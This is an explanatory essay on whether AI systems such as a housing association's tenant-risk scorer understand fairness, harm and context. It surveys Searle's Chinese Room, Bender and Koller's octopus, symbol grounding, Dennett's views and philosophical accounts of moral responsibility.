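# Whether AI Systems Understand Fairness, Harm and Context, and Who Is Responsible for What They Do

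## The question, the systems and the people who build them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that calls for moral judgment when people do it. They rank job applicants, reply to people in distress and carry out tasks for users. Their outputs often express moral judgments, such as that an applicant is a fair choice or that a message is a sign of danger. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers disagree about whether any of these systems understands fairness, harm or context, or only processes the words and numbers associated with them. Much of the interest in this dispute comes from a second one, about who should be held responsible when a system wrongs someone.

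Suppose a housing association has more applicants than flats. It is a non-profit landlord that lets homes at below-market rents. It buys a system that runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. The system scores each applicant for the risk of missed rent and answers tenants' messages about repairs, arrears and other matters. A data curator assembled rent ledgers, references and caseworkers' notes from old tenancies, and a developer trained the system on them. The association is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use on real people, and one of its caseworkers reads the output and decides who gets a flat. One applicant gets a high risk score and no flat, though she would have paid her rent every month. Did the system understand anything about what it was scoring? Who owes her an explanation, or something more?

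### How developers make a language model

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person setting them by hand. It measures the error in the network's output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, repeating this across millions or billions of examples.

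Developers and data workers start by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to balance topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.

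The next step is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might follow it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "The rent is due on the first of the", a well-trained model gives "month" a high probability. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text.

Good predictions depend on how words relate to one another, and the network uses a mechanism called attention to track these relations. In "The tenant left the flat because it was damp", the list of numbers for "it" starts out generic. At each layer, the network computes how relevant other tokens are to "it" and mixes in information from them in proportion, so the numbers come to reflect "flat". The network runs many such operations in parallel, and some specialise in tasks such as matching verbs to their subjects.

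Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. So the housing association's developer would almost certainly start from another company's model. "The developer" would then mean at least two firms, and the one that trained the original model would not know about the association.

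Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a tenant's complaint, it might write more of the complaint. Developers make the model usable through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations, then have people rank alternative answers and adjust the weights to favour the kind that people preferred. Some developers also write down the norms they want and use the document to produce or grade training examples. The model's outputs about fairness or harm therefore have two human sources: the enormous amount of text in which people argued about such things, and the much smaller body of guidance about how the model should behave.

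A model is only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The housing system also needs a connection to the rent ledger, a filter for abusive messages and a screen for the caseworker, and any of these can fail while the model works as intended.

A language model's training objective alone does not settle whether the model understands anything. People often argue that a model that only predicts the next word cannot understand, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for goals other than prediction, and it wrongly treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that language models do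 understand.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Ten years ago, a landlord who wanted risk scores would have used a classifier, which takes a fixed list of features, such as income, past arrears and length of last tenancy, and assigns a label or the probability of one. It learns from past records whose outcomes are known, and it cannot write to a tenant. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) argues that the ethical difference between classifiers and generative systems lies in how people experience them. A generative system models human expression well enough that users tend to treat its output as if an agent had produced it, even when they know better, and this can lead to misplaced trust. For example, a caseworker who would question a risk score of 0.31 on its own may accept it when it comes with a sensible paragraph.

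Language models can also do the classifier's job. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes a method that turns a person's record into short sentences ("Age is: 50 years old"), adds a question with two possible answers, A and B, and takes the risk score from the probabilities the model gives to each letter as the next token. An applicant whose score is above a threshold τ counts as high-risk. Somebody at the association or the developer, not the model, has to choose τ.

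Such scores can be judged separately on calibration and ranking. A score is calibrated if it matches real frequencies, so three in ten of all applicants who score 0.3 should go on to miss rent. Formally, P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who misses rent has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them.

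Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on questions from the US census. The models' scores ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Base models were too unsure and post-trained models too confident, though post-trained models improved when the prompt asked for a probability as a number. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, had a median AUC of 0.72 on the datasets' main tasks, but results ranged from no better than chance to above 0.9. Only 19% of the variation was between datasets and the rest was between questions about the same data, so success on one question was weak evidence of success on another.

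These models are old now and, unlike the housing system, were not trained on the task at hand, so their figures should not be applied to it. The practical lesson holds up better. Even if a system predicts one thing about tenants well, or writes to them tactfully, there is little reason to trust its rent scores until someone has checked them against what tenants did.

### Which system, and which target

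The question "Does AI understand?" is too loose to answer. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target of understanding. The paper distinguishes four levels at which one might identify the system.

| Level | What counts as the system | A question about the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A class of techniques, before anyone trains a particular model | Do language models understand tenancy? |
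| Trained | One particular model with its weights frozen | Does the association's model understand what arrears are? |
| Embedded | That model with resources it draws on as it runs, such as a database or a person's instructions | Does the model, with the rent ledger open to it, understand why this tenant fell behind? |
| Distributed | The model and its resources, or several models, as a single unit | Do the model and the caseworker together understand whether a refusal is fair? |

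The answers can differ from row to row. A model that cannot tell why a tenant stopped paying may be able to once it has access to records showing that her housing benefit stopped the same week. At the distributed level the caseworker is part of the system, so the unit might grasp that a refusal is unfair because she does, which would not show that the model does. If she approves every score without reading the file, the unit may not grasp it at all. Chen and colleagues concede that the levels also blur in practice, because many products that look like one model send each query to one of several models.

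A claim that a system understands also needs to specify what it understands. Knowing what the word "arrears" means, predicting who will fall into arrears, and seeing why it would be wrong to hold a hospital stay against an applicant are different abilities, and a system that has one may lack the others.

Once S and T are fixed, Chen and colleagues ask what kind of understanding the speaker means, since accounts differ on whether it lies in inner structure, abilities, history or experience. They then ask whether the evidence is of the right kind and supports the full claim. They ask these questions partly for a practical reason. Whether it is acceptable to deploy a therapy chatbot could depend on what people think it understands, and two people might agree on every test result but disagree about what it understands.

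### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous a word as "understand". In its weakest sense, it means only that something was a cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a breakdown, though nobody blames the gasket. Moral responsibility is the relation to an act that makes a person open to praise or blame for it, and it requires more than causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but she may well not be to blame. The housing system is responsible for the applicant's rejection, at least as a cause. Whether it could be responsible in any stronger sense is a separate question.

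Legal and moral responsibility overlap but are not the same. Some bad behaviour breaks no law, and the law punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, though the intention may be the same. Under strict liability, the law can also hold people accountable for harm they could not have prevented, so a court might order the association to compensate the applicant without finding that anyone there had behaved badly.

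Responsibility also faces in two directions. Looking back, people ask who was at fault and who should make amends. These can come apart: the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop, and who seems to owe the owner something although the accident was not his fault. Answerability covers this wider ground. It means owing others an explanation, and perhaps an apology or repair, whether or not one deserves blame. (Philosophers do not all use the word this way. For David Shoemaker it concerns a person's evaluative judgments in particular.)

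In the forward-looking sense, a responsibility is a duty, often one that comes with a role. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety before anything has happened to it, and people turn to the captain after a wreck because of that duty. The developer's duty to test the scores and the association's duty to check refusals are of this kind, and both exist on the day the system goes live, before anyone has been wronged.

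Philosophers usually require two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could have influenced the outcome and acted freely enough for it to be her doing. The epistemic condition is that she knew, or should have known, what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall, starting a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse is weaker if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, because most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance excuses a person only partly, if at all.

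Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some require him to have thought that Mary in particular might break her arm, others only that someone might get hurt. Many ask what he could reasonably have foreseen rather than what he actually thought of. This matters a great deal for developers, because they can easily foresee that some refusals will be wrong but can hardly ever foresee a particular one.

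Some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control rather than a separate condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Separating the two is useful in the housing case, though, because one person may have the control and another the knowledge. The caseworker can accept or refuse the applicant but may not know how the score was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that American judges relied on risk scores for defendants without fully understanding how the software calculated them. It also observes that the designers of automated decision systems settle in advance how decisions should be made and rarely see how those decisions affect people. The housing system's developer knows far more than the caseworker about how the scores are produced,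 but has never met an applicant. If nobody meets both conditions for a given harm, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

### Two inferences

Two arguments connect the dispute over whether AI systems understand to the dispute over who is to blame for what they do. The first is that the systems don't understand, so they are only tools, and since tools can't be blamed, their designers are fully responsible. The second is that the systems do understand, so their designers are less responsible, much as a manager seems less to blame when a competent employee knew better and did wrong anyway.

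Both arguments are somewhat persuasive, but both leave out steps. To conclude that the designers are fully responsible, one must also show that they met the control and epistemic conditions, and that nothing the curator, the association or the caseworker did counts toward responsibility. To conclude that the designers are less responsible, one must show that understanding is enough to make a system a candidate for blame, and that the total blame is fixed, so that any blame the system takes on reduces the designers' share.

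## Whether processing patterns can amount to grasping meaning

The argument that AI systems are only tools starts from the claim that they understand nothing. Some philosophers and linguists defend that claim without testing any system, arguing that the way a computer works, or the way a language model learns, rules out understanding no matter how good the system's answers are.

Suppose the rejected applicant fell into arrears during a month in hospital. She writes to ask why she was rejected, and the system replies, "It would be unfair to hold your hospital stay against you." A caseworker could write the same sentence and mean it. The arguments against machine understanding all imply that the system means nothing by "unfair", but some of their reasons are much better than others.

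### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though that detail is not in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

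Searle, who reads English but no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols in the second batch to those in the first and for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to the third. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

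Searle later set the argument out in premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself is not sufficient for content.
4. Therefore, a program by itself is not sufficient for a mind.

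This conclusion is narrower than people often assume. Searle thinks machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He denies only that anything understands merely because it runs the right program. He says understanding depends on physical causes, much as photosynthesis does, and it is an open question whether something other than a brain could have them.

The first premise is true of a program on a shelf, but a program running on a computer is a physical process with effects. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody: recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle later answered that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, since some pattern in the molecules of a wall matches the structure of a word processor. His critics replied that a computer,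 unlike a wall, would still go through the right changes if the input were different. The parody seems to succeed, so Searle needs a further reason to think that running a program lacks the right causal powers, and that reason has to come from the Chinese room thought experiment.

Almost everyone accepts the second premise in some sense, so most of the dispute has been about the third, and about whether the room supports it. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

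The best response to this is the virtual mind reply. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone with different beliefs and memories, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it, even if he runs the program in his head. This blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think that anyone in the room understands Chinese. Searle complains, with some justification, that his opponents assume it.

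Other critics grant that the room contains no understanding, but think this is because it has no contact with the world. According to the robot reply, a computer with a camera and limbs could connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. He also points out that anyone who gives this reply has abandoned the view he was attacking, because they make understanding depend on links to the world as well as on the program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that a program is not enough but rejected the rest of Searle's answer. He argued that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a robot's inner states, but another kind might still be right.

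The other-minds reply is about evidence. People judge from behaviour that others understand Chinese, so why should a computer have to pass a stricter test? Searle says that this misses the point, which is what people attribute to others when they say that they understand, and not how they know it. It must be more than computation with the right output, since the room has that without understanding. But this answer only works if the room has already settled the matter. It also has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If creatures that understand behave exactly like creatures that don't, natural selection could never have favoured the ones that do. (Searle came to tie understanding to consciousness, which raises further problems of its own.)

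Suppose Searle works in the housing association's office, following rules for answering applicants in Chinese. He knows what unfairness is, and he would be indignant on the applicant's behalf if he knew about her. But he hands out the symbol for "unfair" because the rules require it, and his own sense of fairness plays no part. The thought experiment is most persuasive in showing that a person can produce the right moral word without making any moral judgment. However, for the answers to be good, the rules must treat a hospital stay differently from, say, a habit of spending the rent on holidays. The process Searle carries out is therefore sensitive to this difference, even though he may not notice it.

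### Original and derived intentionality

Searle explains why computers seem to mean things by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. A thought about the rent has original intentionality because it is about the rent whether or not anybody interprets it. The word "rent" on a page has derived intentionality because it is about rent only insofar as people read it that way. Searle holds that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. The system's "unfair" would then be like the same word in a printed leaflet, which the applicant reads correctly even though the leaflet understands nothing.

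A language model's words might refer to things through meaning derived from human speakers. Millière and Buckner describe several proposals that build on Saul Kripke's account of names. Kripke argued that a person can refer to someone while knowing almost nothing about them, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to a first naming. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. One difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that the model's design, which makes it continue past usage, can replace this intention, while others drop the requirement.

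Lederman and Mahowald regard language models as a cultural technology whose outputs inherit their meaning from human text, but new names are harder to explain this way. When they had ChatGPT make up a new name for a historical figure, it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and then gave facts about Marion Starlight that were true of Robespierre. No past usage could have fixed what that name referred to. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have the intention needed to refer after all, if that is the best explanation of its behaviour.

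"Unfair" is an old word, so the problem of new names doesn't apply to it. If any of these proposals is right, the system's reply to the applicant means what it would mean in a caseworker's letter. That is far from showing that the system understands what the reply means. People can use a word with its ordinary meaning while barely grasping it, for example when they repeat a doctor's diagnosis to a relative.

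Some critics reject Searle's division. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it is of someone else. It is about Turing because of how it was made, and it needs no interpreter. A machine's inner states might be about things in a similar way. Fred Dretske, who developed a theory of this kind, thought that the history of such states had to include natural selection or learning. That would exclude most machines, but perhaps not those that learn.

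### The octopus and the parrot

Searle's argument is about running a program, wherever that program came from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, instead ask what a system could learn from text. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the communicative intent i. Understanding e means working out i. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is given many examples of e and none of i, so it cannot learn M, however much text it is trained on.

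They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to respond like that to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she gives the reply its meaning. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has no idea what she is talking about and cannot help.

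Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the output "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such questions easily. This counts against the octopus story as a prediction of what systems could do with text, but the argument about meaning could still hold. Bender and Koller consider a similar case, in which models trained on separate texts in two languages learn to translate accurately between them. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could fairly ask what performance would count as evidence of understanding if any success can be reclassified as not requiring it.

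A more direct objection is that text carries traces of the world. Caseworkers wrote that a flat was damp because it was damp, and the rent ledger has a gap in March because a tenant was ill. A model trained on these records is connected to those events, but only through the people who recorded them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models trained only on prediction form inner states that track features of the world, but they warn that this doesn't establish understanding. Bender and Koller can accept that text carries these traces, since they say that models learn a useful reflection of meaning. In their view, the octopus could know everything about how "coconut" relates to "rope" and "mango" and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

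Piantadosi and Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, point out that concepts like "justice" have clear meanings without clear objects to refer to. They hold that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those roles. Calling a refusal unfair implies that someone deserved better, that similar applicants were treated differently or that the reason given was a bad one. If that is most of what "unfair" means, the octopus is in a much better position to understand "unfair" than "coconut".

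One problem with this view is that if a word's role fixes its meaning, a change anywhere in the network threatens to change every meaning in it. It is also unclear whether a model's statistical associations amount to inferences. Someone who calls a refusal unfair is committed to thinking there is a reason to reconsider it, but a model might produce "unfair" and "reconsider" together without one being a reason for the other. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore go further than Piantadosi and Hill and propose a general theory of meaning on which language models already grasp human constructions such as morality. At most, this would give a model a grasp of what people call unfair, and it would leave open whether the model could tell when they are wrong.

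Bender and Koller's argument applies to a base model, but it is doubtful whether it applies to the system that answers the applicant. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they allow that other training data could supply some meaning. One of their examples is a dataset in which people have marked whether one sentence follows from another. Post-training seems to supply data of this kind, because people's rankings of a model's answers are evidence of what they wanted.

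In 2021 Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models. Freire and colleagues read it as a warning against inferring understanding from fluency, because training on text lacks the shared situations and purposes in which people use words. Critics often take the phrase to mean that the models have no abilities or inner structure, which Freire and colleagues call a misreading. They add that the argument behind the warning depends on a theory in which meaning consists in speakers' intentions and in reference to things outside language, and that it fails on theories that locate a word's meaning in its relations to other words.

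### The grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. At some point a symbol has to connect to something that isn't a symbol. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, because each definition only leads to more Chinese. The English dictionary is circular in the same way, since "unfair" leads to "unjust", which leads back to "not fair".

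Language models work on lists of numbers, or vectors, rather than on symbols with fixed definitions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the difficulty remains and ask how such states could be about anything. They distinguish five things that people mean by grounding:

- **Referential:** a state connects to the thing in the world that it is about.
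- **Sensorimotor:** it connects to perception or movement.
- **Relational:** it connects to other representations.
- **Communicative:** speakers adjust to one another until they share a meaning.
- **Epistemic:** it connects to a body of stored knowledge.

They argue that only referential grounding would solve the problem. Links between representations, for example, stay inside the system, so they cannot explain how any representation came to be about something outside it.

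Their positive case rests on a theory of representation that Millière and Buckner set out in more detail. On this theory, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. It must also be possible for the representation to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Instead, it represents flies because its function is to detect them, and it has that function because evolution selected it for helping frogs to catch flies, so the frog makes an error when a bee sets it off.

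Training is a kind of selection too. Pretraining selects states that help to predict words, which seems to give them functions that concern only words. In post-training, however, people favour answers that are factually accurate, among other things. If a state survives this process because it carries correct information about the world, then carrying that information has arguably become its function. On this account, a model does not need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having them would not guarantee that it did.

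This is probably the best case for content in language models, but it is contested. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if models can refer at all, they do so through relations among representations and not by bypassing them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might be just as successful without referential grounding, in which case their success would not be evidence of it. It also notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether models understand language. A model's internal state can represent damp without the model grasping what damp does to a child with asthma.

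"Unfair" is a harder case for the theory than "damp". The people ranking the system's answers can look up its claim to a tenant that a certain kind of mould grows on damp walls, but they have only their own judgment to go on when it calls a refusal unfair. Training might then select a state because it tracks unfairness, what those people consider unfair, or just what pleases them. These differ whenever the people are mistaken, and the ranking process doesn't obviously settle which one the state represents. But children also learn the word largely from the approval and correction of adults, who are sometimes wrong about fairness. If this ambiguity meant that a model's state had no content, it would be hard to explain how children come to mean anything by "unfair".

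### Dennett's alternative

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the demand for inner meaning that the other arguments share. He denies that anything, including a person, has original intentionality. He describes three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. We can predict a volcano's behaviour from the laws of physics (the physical stance), and an alarm clock's from what it is for (the design stance). We can predict a person's by treating them as having beliefs and desires that they will act on (the intentional stance). Dennett thinks the intentional stance also works well for chess computers. He holds that when it reliably reveals patterns in behaviour that the other stances would miss, there is no further question about whether the beliefs are real.

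Not everyone reads him this way. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, treats it as an account of when something has mental states, and asks whether AI systems qualify. She rejects a weak version, which requires only that we can describe a thing as having beliefs, because we can describe a watch that way. She also rejects a strong version, which requires that no other explanation be available, because in principle we could explain people by their neurons. Her test is whether attributing mental states helps explain and predict what the system does.

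Semler argues that AI systems fail even this test, mainly because they are unstable. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a model's answer completely. In a game of twenty questions, a person settles on an object at the start, but a chatbot asked to regenerate its final answer will name a different object each time. Semler also cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase than when it was an unlikely one. The models also sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order, which is rarer in online text. Knowing that the models learned to predict text would lead one to expect these results, while thinking about their beliefs would not.

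People are inconsistent too, but Semler answers that their lapses stand out against a background of stable beliefs, which the models had not shown. This is an empirical claim based on systems from 2023 and 2024, so it may not hold for newer ones. Her argument that next-token prediction is often a simpler explanation of a chatbot's output than beliefs is weaker than the rest of her case, because "it predicted the next token" fits any output. The caseworker cannot use it to predict whether the system will call a refusal fair or unfair. The cipher experiments are better evidence, because the design stance predicted particular mistakes in them.

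We can't rule out that a model has beliefs just because it only predicts tokens. That would be the redescription fallacy, which Millière and Buckner warn against. In an earlier paper that Semler quotes, they compare it to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. A piano is hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate or do arithmetic because this helps it predict. We have to examine the trained model to find out what it learned.

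Dennett's approach at least gives the association something to test. Staff could send the system fifty versions of the applicant's message, some angry, some badly spelled, some with a car accident in place of the hospital stay, and some in which she chose not to pay. If they can predict its answers by assuming that it treats arrears as excusable when the tenant could not avoid them, then on this view they can reasonably say that it believes this. If whether it answers "unfair" depends on the tone of the message, there is no stable belief to attribute. Searle would say that even predictable answers do not show understanding.

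### Which arguments would also count against people

Some of these arguments would also show that people understand nothing. A critic asked Searle to imagine a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and the computer with a man who opens and closes the valves, and said that obviously neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But no single neuron understands Chinese either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil points out that brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's reasoning would rule out human understanding too. The objection that a language model only predicts the next word has the same flaw, since one could equally say that a person's neurons only fire.

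Searle answers that brains plainly produce understanding, so they must have causal powers that pipes lack. This preserves human understanding, but he doesn't say what those powers are, so nobody can check whether a computer has them. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that computers understand, not a proof that they don't. Dennett avoids the double standard by denying that people have original intentionality either.

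The octopus argument does not apply to people, because people don't learn language from text alone. Bender and Koller cite research in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and other studies in which toddlers learned words from adults who were paying attention to the same thing they were. The octopus argument and Harnad's dictionary argument both concern systems with no access to the world beyond text, and developers can partly answer them by training a model on text paired with images or on interaction with people. Searle's argument, if it works, applies to a robot as much as to a chatbot. Semler's objection does not depend on senses or bodies, and it would no longer apply if a system's answers became stable enough.

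For the housing association, a camera would help with some words more than others. Photographs from repair visits could connect "damp" to damp walls, but no photograph shows that a refusal was unfair. To see that, a person has to know why the applicant missed her rent, how the association treated others in her position and whether it had a good reason for the difference.

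## The difference between doing a task well and comprehending it

A system could reach the right verdict on a refusal without knowing any of these things. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. Competence is the ability to do a task well. Comprehension, which most philosophers call understanding, is a grasp of what one is doing and why it works. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) gives the example of a cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick gets more food this way, so there is a good reason for what it does, but it doesn't know the reason and doesn't need to.

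In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), a summary of his 2017 book, Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, because no mind represents them until a biologist works them out. The housing system might benefit from one too. If tenants who fell behind while in hospital nearly always resumed paying once home, a system that learned from their records might give little weight to such arrears. There is a good reason to do so, because an illness in March is weak evidence of whether someone will pay in October. A caseworker who disregarded the same arrears would probably have that reason in mind, but the system might apply the weighting without representing the reason.

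Before Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, computers were people who did calculations for scientists and engineers, and many of them had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed that doing these calculations doesn't require knowing what arithmetic is, because a machine can do them perfectly by following simple rules for manipulating symbols.

This sounds like Searle's Chinese room, but Dennett draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks comprehension is made of competences. Cells are full of proteins that copy, cut and carry things without comprehending anything, and brains are made of cells. He asks why comprehension should be the only ability of living things that can't come from parts that lack it. He therefore expects no sharp line between systems that comprehend and systems that don't. The more competent a system becomes, the less convincing it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. Lindeman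 (2018), in a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, notes that Dennett refuses on principle to say where in evolution comprehension first appeared.

The argument makes it plausible that parts that don't comprehend can form something that does, but it doesn't show that any particular collection of parts does so. Dennett adds that the parts need the right organisation, and he thinks language supplies much of this organisation in people. Stone (2018), in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett*, quotes his view that comprehension lets us treat any topic as a thing to examine, because we can represent it in words or diagrams. The caseworker can write down her reason for disregarding the arrears, look for exceptions and notice that the reason doesn't cover a tenant whose illness is permanent. But words alone aren't enough for comprehension, and Dennett points out that language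 is useful partly because people can pass on recipes and advice they only half understand.

Linguists use "competence" differently, to mean a speaker's underlying command of her language. They contrast it with performance, which is what she actually says, perhaps when tired or distracted. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, describe linguistic competence as speakers' ability to understand their language. Competence in this sense includes understanding, whereas competence in Dennett's sense can exist without any. The linguists' contrast is still useful here because, as Chen and colleagues observe, performance can hide an ability or exceed it. A tenant who misspells half the words in her message may know English perfectly well, and a tourist who has memorised twenty phrases may sound fluent but be unable to follow a reply.

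### The table and the formula

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of distances observed for certain times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observed distances, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times in the table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

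Many people would still say that only EQUATION captures how distance depends on time. It implies that an object falls four times as far in twice the time. It also gives the distance for two and a half seconds (about 30.6 metres), which may not be in the table. Someone could predict a fall on the Moon by putting the Moon's gravity into the formula, but would need new observations to make a table for it. The philosopher James Woodward holds that seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, which the table doesn't help answer.

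However, if every fall that anyone asks about is in the table, LOOK-UP is the better system to buy. Similarly, a landlord whose applicants all closely resemble past tenants might do best with a system that matches them to old cases. Such a system works poorly when an applicant is unlike any past tenant.

Which system understands more depends on what understanding is. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal structures, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. EQUATION has such a representation and LOOK-UP doesn't, and the test scores are only indirect evidence of whether a system has one. These accounts need a criterion for which structures count, and it seems that a structure with no effect on behaviour shouldn't. If a brain scan showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but she kept misapplying the law, we would hesitate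 to say she understood it.

Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do. An ability usually extends beyond the questions on one test, and LOOK-UP fails for any time that isn't in its table. An ability-based account can therefore also conclude that EQUATION understands more, even though LOOK-UP has the higher score. Deciding how far an ability extends is hard. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only objects falling in a vacuum. Test scores also become worse evidence once developers optimise a system for the test.

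Some philosophers add a requirement about a system's history. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". Chen and colleagues explain that, on this view, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures for that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. They also describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex by talking to her. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If the therapist understands only the first Alex, its history must be the reason. LOOK-UP could largely meet this requirement, since its entries may come from real falling objects, but it is doubtful that it understands gravity.

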